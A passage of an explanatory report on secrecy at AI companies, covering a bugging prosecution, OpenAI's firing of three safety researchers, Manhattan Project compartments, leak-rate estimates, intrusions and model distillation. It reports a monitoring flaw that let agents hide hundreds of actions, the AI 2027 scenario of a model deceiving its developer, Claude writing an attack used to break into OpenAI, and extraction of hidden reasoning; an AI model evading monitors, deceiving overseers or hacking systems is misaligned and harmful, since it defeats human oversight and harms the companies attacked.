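
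In November, Rizk asked the court to release Alfozan. The motion said that prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Prosecutors replied that the motion wrongly assumed their investigation was complete.

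Their own position was close to what the motion described. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports they had said they were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage, trade-secret theft or work for a foreign government. But at the hearing on 24 November, Parker said investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer.

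These statements can be reconciled. To prove theft of trade secrets, prosecutors must show that someone meant to use a secret to benefit someone other than its owner, and knew or intended that this would harm the owner, so having the material isn't enough. Parker may also have been referring to the recordings themselves. The wiretap charge doesn't require an intent to use the secrets, so prosecutors could win their case without showing what the recordings were for.

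Prosecutors have so far used the evidence about Saudi Arabia mainly to argue that Alfozan would flee. They say he was in frequent contact on WhatsApp throughout 2025 and 2026 with a member of the Saudi royal family, who was recruiting him for an AI project. In May the royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and Alfozan replied "100", which prosecutors read as agreement. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026) reports that the Saudi consulate also offered to help fund his bail.

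A spy could pass information to these contacts, but they are also consistent with a job offer. Alfozan had said on an Arabic-language podcast that he wanted to gain experience in America and eventually return home. The Los Angeles Times also found him listed as a venture partner at RAED Ventures, an investment firm in Riyadh. A yearly declaration of outside interests would cover such a role. Pernik has urged people not to make assumptions about his client because he is Saudi.

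On 19 October, Tse found a "significant" risk that Alfozan would not appear in court, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). Five weeks later, Tse ordered Alfozan's release, saying that "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now". According to Hindustan Times' *'No spy story'*, Alfozan had to pay $500,000, and three longtime friends guaranteed the rest. He also had to wear a GPS ankle monitor, obey a curfew and stay in the Northern District of California.

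The next day, prosecutors asked the court to send him back to jail, arguing that his ties to Saudi Arabia gave him as much reason to leave as before. His lawyer says he is complying with every condition and isn't a flight risk. The court scheduled a hearing for 3 December. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a later date.

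## What secrecy costs research and safety oversight

On 1 October 2026, the day after OpenAI's sweep team found the recorder, the company dismissed three safety researchers over their handling of sensitive information. No public evidence connects the two events. But the researchers' work included talking to outsiders about dangers in OpenAI's models, so the dismissals raised the question of what a company loses by guarding its secrets closely. AI companies have published almost no measurements of these losses, and some of the best evidence still comes from the Manhattan Project.

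### Slower research, fewer recruits and repeated work

People who don't know what their work is for can't easily spot mistakes or suggest better ways to do it. The physicist Richard Feynman gave an example in *Los Alamos from Below*, a 1975 talk about his time on the Manhattan Project. Young technicians at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers meant. After Feynman took over the group, the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, got permission to tell them what the work was for. They started working at night without supervision and invented faster procedures. By Feynman's count, the group solved three problems in the nine months before the briefing and nine in the three months after it.

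Feynman told this story 30 years later, and the group had also just changed its leader, so he may have given the briefing too much credit. OpenAI's staff complained that tenting slowed their work too, but nobody has published an estimate of the time lost. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, who proposed that outside auditors work in SCIFs, ask whether this would cut the auditors' productivity by 20 per cent, by half or by a factor of ten, and leave the question to future research. A company could start measuring the delay by logging how long requests between its compartments take.

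Secrecy may also put off recruits. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, warn that strict measures such as isolated networks could make it harder to attract people used to Silicon Valley's open culture. Researchers also build their reputations by publishing, and someone who spends three years on a compartmented project has little to show the next employer. Apple, long secretive about its AI research, announced in December 2016 that its researchers could publish, after years of complaints that secrecy hurt hiring. But some researchers will accept secrecy for high pay and a chance to work on the strongest models, so the net loss of recruits is unknown.

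Teams that can't see one another's results also repeat one another's failures. Suppose there are 400 plausible ideas for improving a model and each of *k* teams picks 100 at random:

different ideas tested = 400 × (1 − 0.75^*k*)

If each team picked 100 ideas at random from the same 400 without sharing its list, two teams would test about 175 different ideas between them, and four would test about 273. If they shared their lists, two teams could test 200 and four could test all 400. Real researchers tend to favour the same promising ideas, so their choices would probably overlap more. Some repetition is useful, because a result that two teams reach independently is more reliable.

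A larger loss occurs when nobody combines two teams' work. During the war, the US Navy ran a uranium enrichment project separate from the Army's. Its method was too weak to produce bomb material alone, but in spring 1944 Oppenheimer realised that slightly enriched uranium from it could feed the Army's plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The Army built a plant to do this that year. Both secrecy and rivalry between the two services had kept the projects apart.

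### Uranium at Oak Ridge

Feynman's talk also includes a well-known story of secrecy creating a danger. As he tells it, the physicist Emilio Segrè visited Oak Ridge from Los Alamos and saw workers wheeling around a tank of green uranium solution. Segrè asked whether they would handle the enriched material the same way, and they said they would.

The officers in charge knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and reasoned that the plant would never have that much in one place. They didn't know that a chain reaction needs far less uranium when it is dissolved in water, because water slows neutrons and slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily. The workers under them didn't know what they were making.

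Los Alamos sent Feynman to explain the process to the plant's managers. On Oppenheimer's advice, he told them that Los Alamos couldn't take responsibility for the plant's safety unless they knew how the process worked. A senior officer thought about it for five minutes and agreed to let him explain. Engineers then redesigned parts of the plant.

James Gleick's biography *Genius* (1992), which draws on wartime documents, supports the outline of the story, including Feynman's inspection of Oak Ridge for this hazard. The physics is also right, though Feynman remembered that water reduces the uranium needed for a chain reaction by a factor of 100, when the factor is closer to 25 or 30. In modern safety data, about 0.8 kilograms of highly enriched uranium dissolved in water can sustain a chain reaction, compared with more than 20 kilograms of solid metal.

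The likely result would have been a deadly burst of radiation, not a nuclear explosion. Such an accident happened at Oak Ridge in June 1958, when enriched uranium solution drained into a drum that workers expected to fill with water, according to *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (2000), from Los Alamos National Laboratory. The radiation reached eight people, none of whom died. The plant's staff had known about the danger for more than a decade by then, so telling people about a hazard reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

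The officers believed they had told the plant's staff everything necessary, but the officers couldn't judge that because they didn't understand the hazard themselves. The owner of an AI compartment can make the same mistake by leaving out someone who would have recognised a problem.

Reviews by outsiders show that AI companies do miss problems of this kind. In summer 2026, OpenAI let one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, test the system that monitors its AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new flaws, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how, a year earlier, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation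 found two new security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. The government team first thought attackers couldn't use the flaws and found out otherwise only after further analysis, so a quick review by outsiders might have produced false reassurance.

Secrecy isn't to blame for every missed danger. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a letter from 20 House Democrats. According to the letter, two OpenAI employees told executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast.

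### When only a few people know

The people who know about a powerful model also decide what to do with it. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, imagines an American company whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. In early 2027, the only people who know the full abilities of its newest model are the team that built it, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen government officials, and Chinese spies. China then steals the model. Later that year, the company finds signs that a more advanced model is deceiving it, and the public learns of this only through a leaked memo. A small committee of company leaders and officials decides whether to keep using the model.

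Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that secrecy would leave a few busy people, under pressure to continue, to judge whether the system is safe, while outside scientists couldn't correct them. He also argues that whoever controlled the system could use it to gain power over everyone else. In *Time* in 2024, he and the policy analyst Dean Ball called on companies to disclose new abilities, the goals they train models to follow and their reasons for thinking a model is safe, and to protect whistleblowers.

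A scenario isn't evidence that any of this will happen, but Oak Ridge and the reviews of OpenAI's systems support one part of the argument, that people outside a small group can find mistakes the group has missed. The claim about power is harder to test in advance. Delaney and Acharya, who want companies to tell the government more about their unreleased models, say that companies have more reason to keep a model internal the more it can speed up research. If they are right, the models that give their owners the most power will be the hardest for outsiders to examine.

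Companies reply that disclosure can help rivals and attackers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says some safety information could be useful to malicious actors, and treats details of computing power and training as commercially sensitive. Even trusted partners can leak secrets. Volkov and colleagues recount that a model from the French company Mistral leaked in January 2024, reportedly through an employee of a company Mistral had shared it with. Attackers also target reviewers. METR's *Updates* lists two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key to publicly available models and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they didn't reach anything sensitive.

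The Mistral leak is a good reason not to hand out copies of weights, but a company can describe a model's dangers without sharing its weights. Disclosure is harder when describing a danger also reveals the company's methods. On 1 September 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused", and also worried about starting a race to build models that nobody can monitor, according to Mint. Staff at several AI companies had already been discussing such designs that summer, so rivals may have learned little from the article.

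### The three dismissals

To see what a reasoning model is planning, safety staff read the steps it writes out. Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak led a 2025 paper, co-written by Jasmine Wang and others, that urged companies to keep this monitoring possible. All three later worked at OpenAI, where they raised concerns about new designs that could make models harder to understand or control.

In August 2026 Balesni helped write a proposal for companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. He says he shared it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, that it contained no company secrets, and that OpenAI had given him permission to discuss the subject. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR had hired Greenblatt to help with the investigation, and Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an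 encrypted messaging app.

After the Astra article, OpenAI opened a leak investigation. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete automatically. California law generally bars employers from asking to see personal messages, except those the employer reasonably believes are relevant to an investigation of misconduct. About a week later, OpenAI called the three into separate, simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October.

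| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI gave no details |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He denies leaking anything |
| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it |

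OpenAI says the three broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that it didn't dismiss them for raising safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a note in which OpenAI's research leaders say the investigation found a breach beyond what the researchers had described in public. The company later spoke of a "pattern of misconduct" but gave no public details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. It told reporters that it hadn't approved Signal, that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals, and that it had no problem with Wang's access itself.

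All three fired researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Greenblatt denies passing secrets to The Information. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says he believes OpenAI dismissed him for warning about the loss of monitoring.

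Outsiders can't settle this dispute without the evidence. The researchers could have broken a rule about approved channels without revealing a secret, in which case much of what both sides say would be true. In 2024, OpenAI dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He also disputed the allegation, saying he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

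Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in the dispute, but the fear would be reasonable whatever OpenAI's motives were, since employees who don't know what the three dismissed researchers did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it. The House members asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what they had shared, with whom, and why it was grounds for dismissal. A company could reduce the fear by having a board committee or an independent lawyer examine the evidence before it dismisses anyone whose job is to report dangers, and by then publishing the rule that the person broke.

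### What outside evaluators may see

Giving an evaluator full access to a company's secrets risks leaks, but an evaluator with no access has to rely on public claims. Companies have tried several arrangements between these extremes. In 2025, Anthropic showed METR internal documents, answered its questions in writing and let it interview key employees (METR, 2025). The newer agreements differ most in who controls what the evaluator publishes.

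| Review in 2026 | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, June | The model, its full written reasoning and answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post |
| OpenAI's monitoring system, July and August | Internal code, documents and some technical staff; two escorted researchers, on devices that never left the building | OpenAI could redact the public summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose the redactions |
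| Anthropic's risks and safety practices, from October | Six METR staff with company laptops, office space and internal tools | Anthropic can't veto publication but can require redactions in narrow, agreed categories |

Anthropic calls the last arrangement "employee-like access". Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted. It must also keep the six team members apart from the rest of its staff on this work. Other evaluators get less; SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, for example, needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes.

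Anthropic excludes architectures, which are the subject of the OpenAI researchers' warnings. METR can still test how a model behaves, but it may not learn that a company is planning a design with less readable reasoning until the company has built it.

In the OpenAI pilot, METR and Redwood gave the company a 61-page report but published only a broad summary, from which OpenAI redacted some findings. The evaluators explained that the pilot was never meant to make the monitoring system fully transparent to the public, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't checked the fixes. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators access similar to employees'.

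Even under the Anthropic agreement, the public has to rely on METR's judgment. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

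Earlier redactions mattered less. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI models and found that none of the five redacted passages would have significantly improved the public's understanding of the risk. An assessment of how much AI speeds up research is closer to the company's commercial secrets, so future reviews of such assessments will probably face similar cuts.

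These arrangements are voluntary. A state can demand documents but may not get useful answers. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over attacks by the company's AI agents. The state alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general, and no court has tested the allegations.

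### Keeping secrets without blinding oversight

A company can give safety staff access to its compartments by default, so that a compartment's owner has to give a reason for excluding them. Adding five safety researchers to the 40 people on LANTERN's list would raise the yearly chance of a leak from 18 to 20 per cent, using the earlier assumption of a 0.5 per cent chance per person. Different researchers should cover different compartments, so that none of them can see everything.

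This wouldn't have prevented the dismissals at OpenAI. The three researchers already knew enough to object, and the trouble came from their contacts with outsiders. Safety staff who appear on many lists will also come under suspicion after many leaks, which is another reason to require good evidence before accusing them.

Cleared outside reviewers would have helped more if OpenAI had told its staff in writing who the reviewers were, what they could discuss and which channels to use. Korbak has since called for such rules. The company should keep messages sent through the approved channel, because the record can clear an employee as well as incriminate one. Under a rule like Anthropic's, Korbak would have known how much he could discuss with METR. The rule would have protected Balesni less, because his subject was architectures. A company could make a narrow exception by letting one or two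 reviewers examine a planned design in a closed room and report only whether people could still monitor it.

A company can also publish a model's abilities and risks while withholding the methods behind it. For Astra, that could mean publishing how often monitors catch the model misbehaving, without explaining the design. OpenAI says its report on Astra and its published tests already address this subject. Good published data would let staff argue about the danger without revealing secrets, but it wouldn't resolve a dispute over what someone said in a private chat.

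California's SB 53 similarly lets companies redact trade secrets from the safety documents they must publish, but they have to describe and justify each redaction, as far as their security allows, and keep the full text for five years. Large developers also have to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, which gives the state some information about models the public has never seen.

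### What the law protects

Since January 2026, SB 53 has also protected employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not stop them from reporting a danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate, and may not punish them for doing so. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's AI safety rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

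Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and update the person who made a report monthly on what they have done about it. If an employee proves in court that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

The law probably covers the three OpenAI researchers' jobs. Their warnings to managers could qualify for protection if they reasonably believed that less readable models posed a catastrophic risk. Their conversations with METR and Greenblatt almost certainly wouldn't, because neither is a government authority or a colleague.

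Other American laws leave much the same gap. California's general whistleblower law covers every employee, but mainly for reports of suspected lawbreaking, and a dangerous model design may break no law. Federal law protects reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission about misleading investors, but the Defend Trade Secrets Act doesn't cover conversations with evaluators. The European Union's whistleblower rules go further. They have covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2026, and they protect people who go to the press as a last resort. An OpenAI employee in San Francisco who wants protection is safer taking a concern to a manager or the government, and getting a lawyer's advice before discussing it with an evaluator.

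## How well secrecy and sweeps have worked

Inspectors searched American buildings in Moscow for years before anyone found the altered typewriters, and until then the searches seemed to be working. A company judging its own defences has the same difficulty. Suppose thieves take secrets from it three times in a year and it has a 20 per cent chance of noticing each theft. The chance that it notices none of them is 0.8³, or 51 per cent. A year without a known theft is weak evidence of safety, because it is only about twice as likely at a company that lost nothing as at this one. Even the sweep that found OpenAI's recorder after about two days looked less impressive once prosecutors said the engineer's computer held dozens of other recordings.

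Companies also choose what to disclose. OpenAI told its staff about the 2023 intrusion in April of that year, but the public learned of it only when *The New York Times* reported it in July 2024. Outsiders otherwise depend on court cases, anonymous employees and hackers who want publicity. These sources mostly reveal security failures, because there is nothing to report when a spy gives up. No published study appears to compare similar companies with and without compartments, or with and without regular sweeps. That leaves case histories, and people cite the Manhattan Project most often.

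### The Manhattan Project's spies

Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted each person to know only what their own job required. At its peak the project employed nearly 129,000 people, according to AI Frontiers, and most of them learned they had been helping to build a bomb only when the United States used one. Harry Truman received a full briefing only after he became president.

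Los Alamos was more open inside its fence. Oppenheimer held a weekly colloquium where scientists with the right badge discussed the problems of the whole laboratory, although Groves disliked the idea. These scientists were an exception to the claim in AI Frontiers that staff could discuss their work only with their closest colleagues.

At least four people at Los Alamos spied for the Soviet Union. The three best-known all gave away parts of the design of the plutonium bomb, in which a shell of explosives squeezes a ball of plutonium until it detonates.

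| Spy | Work at Los Alamos | What he passed on | What compartments did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Theoretical physicist who worked on the squeezing, known as implosion | A detailed description of the bomb, with dimensions; before that, work on uranium enrichment in New York | Limited what he knew in New York, but hardly at Los Alamos |
| Theodore Hall | Physicist who measured test implosions | An account of the implosion method | Little, because he needed the method for his job |
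| David Greenglass | Army machinist who made parts for the explosive shell | Sketches of moulds and a rough cross-section of the bomb | Kept his knowledge shallow, though he picked up more from conversation |

Fuchs did the most damage. By his own account, he knew little about the plutonium side of the project until he moved to Los Alamos in August 1944, so for several months the separation between sites limited what he could betray. In June 1945, he gave a Soviet courier the design of a bomb that the Americans hadn't yet tested. A stricter rule inside Los Alamos might have kept some of this from him, but he was one of the people designing the bomb, and they had to know how it worked.

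Greenglass's case is the best evidence that compartments worked. He testified that he learned what the laboratory was building from his wife, who had heard it from his brother-in-law, the Soviet agent Julius Rosenberg. His sketches were crude, and physicists have argued ever since about whether they were useful. They probably helped Soviet scientists mainly as confirmation, because the scientists also had accounts from Fuchs and Hall, neither of whom knew about the other, and could check the three sources against each other.

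Sweeps for microphones would not have caught any of the three, who carried the secrets out in their heads or on paper. Vetting failed too. The Americans accepted Fuchs's British clearance, although British security files contained a report that he was a communist. American codebreakers eventually exposed him by reading old Soviet telegrams, and he confessed in January 1950. The government never charged Hall, and the public learned what he had done only in the 1990s. Historians identified the fourth spy, Oscar Seborer, in 2019.

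The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the plutonium bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. David Holloway, in his history *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimated that spying had saved the Soviets a year or two. Even with the stolen drawings, they had to find uranium, build reactors and train engineers, and on his estimate this work accounted for most of the four-year gap. An AI company's rival may need much less time, because it often already has the computers and engineers.

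Leopold Aschenbrenner, the researcher OpenAI dismissed in 2024, finds a more encouraging lesson in the project's early days. His essay series Situational Awareness recounts that the physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish measurements showing that graphite would work in a reactor. The German physicist Walther Bothe got his own graphite measurement wrong in 1941. With no published figure to check it against, the Germans turned to heavy water, which was scarce, and Aschenbrenner says this doomed their project. The historian Mark Walker has disputed that account, because another German physicist soon traced the problem to impurities and the army decided that pure graphite would cost too much. Fermi's silence may still have delayed the Germans, but it probably wasn't decisive.

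### Estimating how long a secret lasts

David Robert Grimes, a physicist, tried to turn such cases into a general estimate in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). He wanted to show that the huge plots some people believe in, such as a faked Moon landing, would soon have come to light. He assumed that each of *N* people who know a secret has the same small chance *p* of exposing it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. The chance that the secret is out after *t* years is then:

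*L* = 1 − exp(−*t* × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*))

Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that came out, assuming that the chance of exposure had reached 50 per cent by the time each one did.

| Secret | People who knew, in his estimate | Years until exposure | Leaks per million people a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The NSA's PRISM surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
| The Tuskegee study, which left black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
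| Unreliable forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes used the lowest rate to give the plotters the benefit of the doubt. At that rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with less than a 5 per cent chance of exposure, but only about 125 could keep one for a century.

For 1,000 people over ten years, the formula gives a 4 per cent chance of exposure at the lowest rate and 89 per cent at the highest. Readers also found a mathematical error in the versions where the group shrinks as members die. It made the chance that the secret had already come out rise and then fall, which is impossible, and the journal published a correction in 2016. Grimes also treats a yearly probability as if it were the average number of leaks. This hardly affects the results for small groups, but it means that in the version with a constant group, the chance of exposure in one year never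 passes 63 per cent, however many people know the secret.

His data have more serious weaknesses. The Tuskegee researchers had published their work in medical journals for decades, so it was hardly a secret. The figure of 30,000 is roughly the NSA's whole staff. Most of them presumably knew nothing about PRISM, so the true rate among those who did was probably higher. All three cases are also secrets that came out. Including unexposed secrets would lower the rate, but no one can count them.

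Grimes was also measuring public exposure. Spies want the public and the project's owner to believe the secret is safe, so a project can be penetrated for years and still count as a success in his model. Four spies are known to have worked at Los Alamos. If 3,000 people worked there for an average of two years, that is roughly 667 spies per million workers per year, more than 160 times Grimes's lowest rate of exposure. The workforce figure is a round assumption, and any undiscovered spies would raise the rate.

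Applied to the earlier formula for leaks from a compartment, these rates give the following yearly chances:

| Rate per person | 40 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Grimes's lowest | 0.02% | 0.4% |
| Grimes's highest | 1% | 22% |
| Known spies at Los Alamos | 3% | 49% |
| The 0.5% assumed for LANTERN | 18% | 99% |

The rate assumed for LANTERN is about seven times the Los Alamos rate. It may be too high, though it also covers careless talk and leaks to reporters, which the count of spies leaves out. The data aren't enough to determine the rate for an AI company, but they suggest that a planner should worry far more about a secret that 1,000 people know than one that 40 know, whichever of these rates is right.

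### Three intrusions at AI companies

Compartments would have been most useful against the 2023 intruder, who by OpenAI's account took details of GPT-4 from company-wide Slack channels. A sweep would have made no difference, but a separate channel for the GPT-4 team would have kept those details from him unless he had taken over a team member's account.

Aschenbrenner had written a memo that year called "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", and he gave it to some board members after the intrusion, NDTV reports. The breach supported his claim that outsiders could get in, but not his claim that China had. OpenAI believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, according to *The New York Times*. Some staff had complained about security before ChatGPT appeared, and came away thinking managers cared more about keeping up with competitors. OpenAI responds that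 it invests heavily in defences against insiders, criminals and states.

Hacktron's researchers got further in July 2026. On the 23rd they found a flaw in how Discourse, the software behind OpenAI's public forum, handled image files. According to Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*, they asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to write an attack, but this didn't work. Anthropic released Opus 5 that evening, and by the next day Claude had found a way in. The attack yielded sign-in tokens, strings of characters that prove a user has logged in. To the researchers' surprise, the tokens also worked on ChatGPT, and some belonged to OpenAI employees whose accounts led to the monorepo.

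People familiar with OpenAI's systems told the newspaper that the monorepo holds many of the company's algorithmic secrets, though OpenAI denies that it contains the critical details of its models. OpenAI's own review found "limited reads" of information about private repositories and code changes, which is consistent with the researchers' statement that they stopped before looking at sensitive data.

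Giving each compartment its own repositories could have limited what the stolen accounts could reach, though the researchers would still have got in. One of OpenAI's repairs applied the need-to-know rule to software by narrowing what a forum token can access.

Cathedral Systems needed less than 12 hours to get into Anthropic. Its staff had spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success. AI agents then found a way in through business software from other suppliers and reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Cathedral reported its findings in early October 2026 through Anthropic's programme for paying outsiders who find flaws.

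The two companies disagree about how serious this was. According to Inc. Russia, which relays a *Washington Post* article, Anthropic replied that Cathedral reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but no code, weights or customers' conversations with Claude. It said that its monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral's report, that it cut off access the same day, and that it has found no sign of anyone else using the flaws. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not revealing everything it had done. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum.

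Cathedral sells security services to the US government and has since become a partner of OpenAI, so it gains from making weaknesses at Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, look alarming. Anthropic has the opposite interest. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI company Cognition, has less at stake than either. He read Cathedral's findings, called them serious, and said Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better.

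An intruder who steals transcripts made by automatic note-takers can get much the same material as from a hidden recorder, for every meeting the software transcribed. A sweep of the room won't reveal the theft. Banning automatic note-takers from sensitive meetings would have helped more than a sweep. So would a separate workspace for model research, if no sales or personnel software had permission to read it. RBC-Ukraine's *Пробили захист за 12 годин* mentions that an Anthropic developer resigned publicly in September, partly because staff discussed critical work on Slack.

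None of the three intrusions is known to have reached model weights. That is modest evidence that companies protect weights better than conversation, though these intruders may not have tried hard to get them. The small effort involved is more worrying, since three researchers working for three days fall within the resources of OC2, the second-weakest of RAND's five classes of attacker. A criminal could start with even less. The security firm ThreatDown told the *Wall Street Journal* (in an article republished by Mint) that illicit accounts with similar hacking abilities sell for as little as $800.

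### Hiring, rediscovery and distillation

A competitor can often get the benefit of a secret without entering the building, most simply by hiring someone who knows it. Situational Awareness repeats a story from Aschenbrenner's friends that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, emailed nearly everyone named on the paper for Google's Gemini model to offer senior jobs. The story is hearsay, but companies do compete for researchers. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and the next month Meta made Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT, chief scientist of its new AI laboratory.

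If 2 per cent of the 40 people who know about LANTERN join a competitor each year, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one does so within the method's 7.6-month lead. If 10 per cent leave each year, the chance is 93 per cent. Most people who leave will keep their old employer's documents to themselves, but they will remember which approaches worked. A compartment reduces the number of people who know about a method, but it does not stop those people from leaving. Higher pay, or another reason to stay, may protect an insight better than further security measures.

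Rivals also make the same discoveries independently. British government mathematicians invented public-key cryptography, the basis of secure internet traffic, in the early 1970s and kept it secret. American academics had published equivalent methods by 1977. OpenAI put its reasoning model o1 in its strictest tent and released a preview in September 2024. Just over four months later, DeepSeek published R1, a comparable model, and an account of its training. Mark Chen, then OpenAI's chief research officer, said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the same core ideas. Secrecy may have prevented an earlier copy, but OpenAI's lead didn't last long once o1 was on sale.

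OpenAI also suspected DeepSeek of distillation. In a disclosure quoted by Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from American models and had disguised where their requests came from. Both explanations can be right, since a laboratory can invent a training method and use someone else's model to produce the examples.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the most detailed figures for this route. It accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

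In July 2026 the target was hidden reasoning, the text a model writes while it thinks. Companies conceal most of this text, partly because it makes such good training material. OpenAI sends it to customers' software in encrypted form and receives it back with the next request. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* explains that the operators copied the encrypted text into a new conversation and asked a model there to write it out. They did not break the encryption but "manipulated model interactions", as OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* puts it.

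OpenAI counted 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July and says it had stopped the campaign by 28 July, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. It didn't say how many requests succeeded. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI blamed people associated with Moonshot for a core part of the activity but offered no hard evidence. Earlier in July, Moonshot had denied that distillation produced its Kimi K3 model. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that China's Ministry of Commerce rejected similar American accusations in September and called distillation a neutral and widely used technique.

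How much a company gains by training its model on another model's answers is uncertain. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) says the gain depends partly on how many answers the company collects and how much computing power it has. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says a proper test would require training the same model twice, with and without the copied answers, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. It argues that the companies wouldn't go to such trouble for nothing, which is reasonable but doesn't show how large the gain is.

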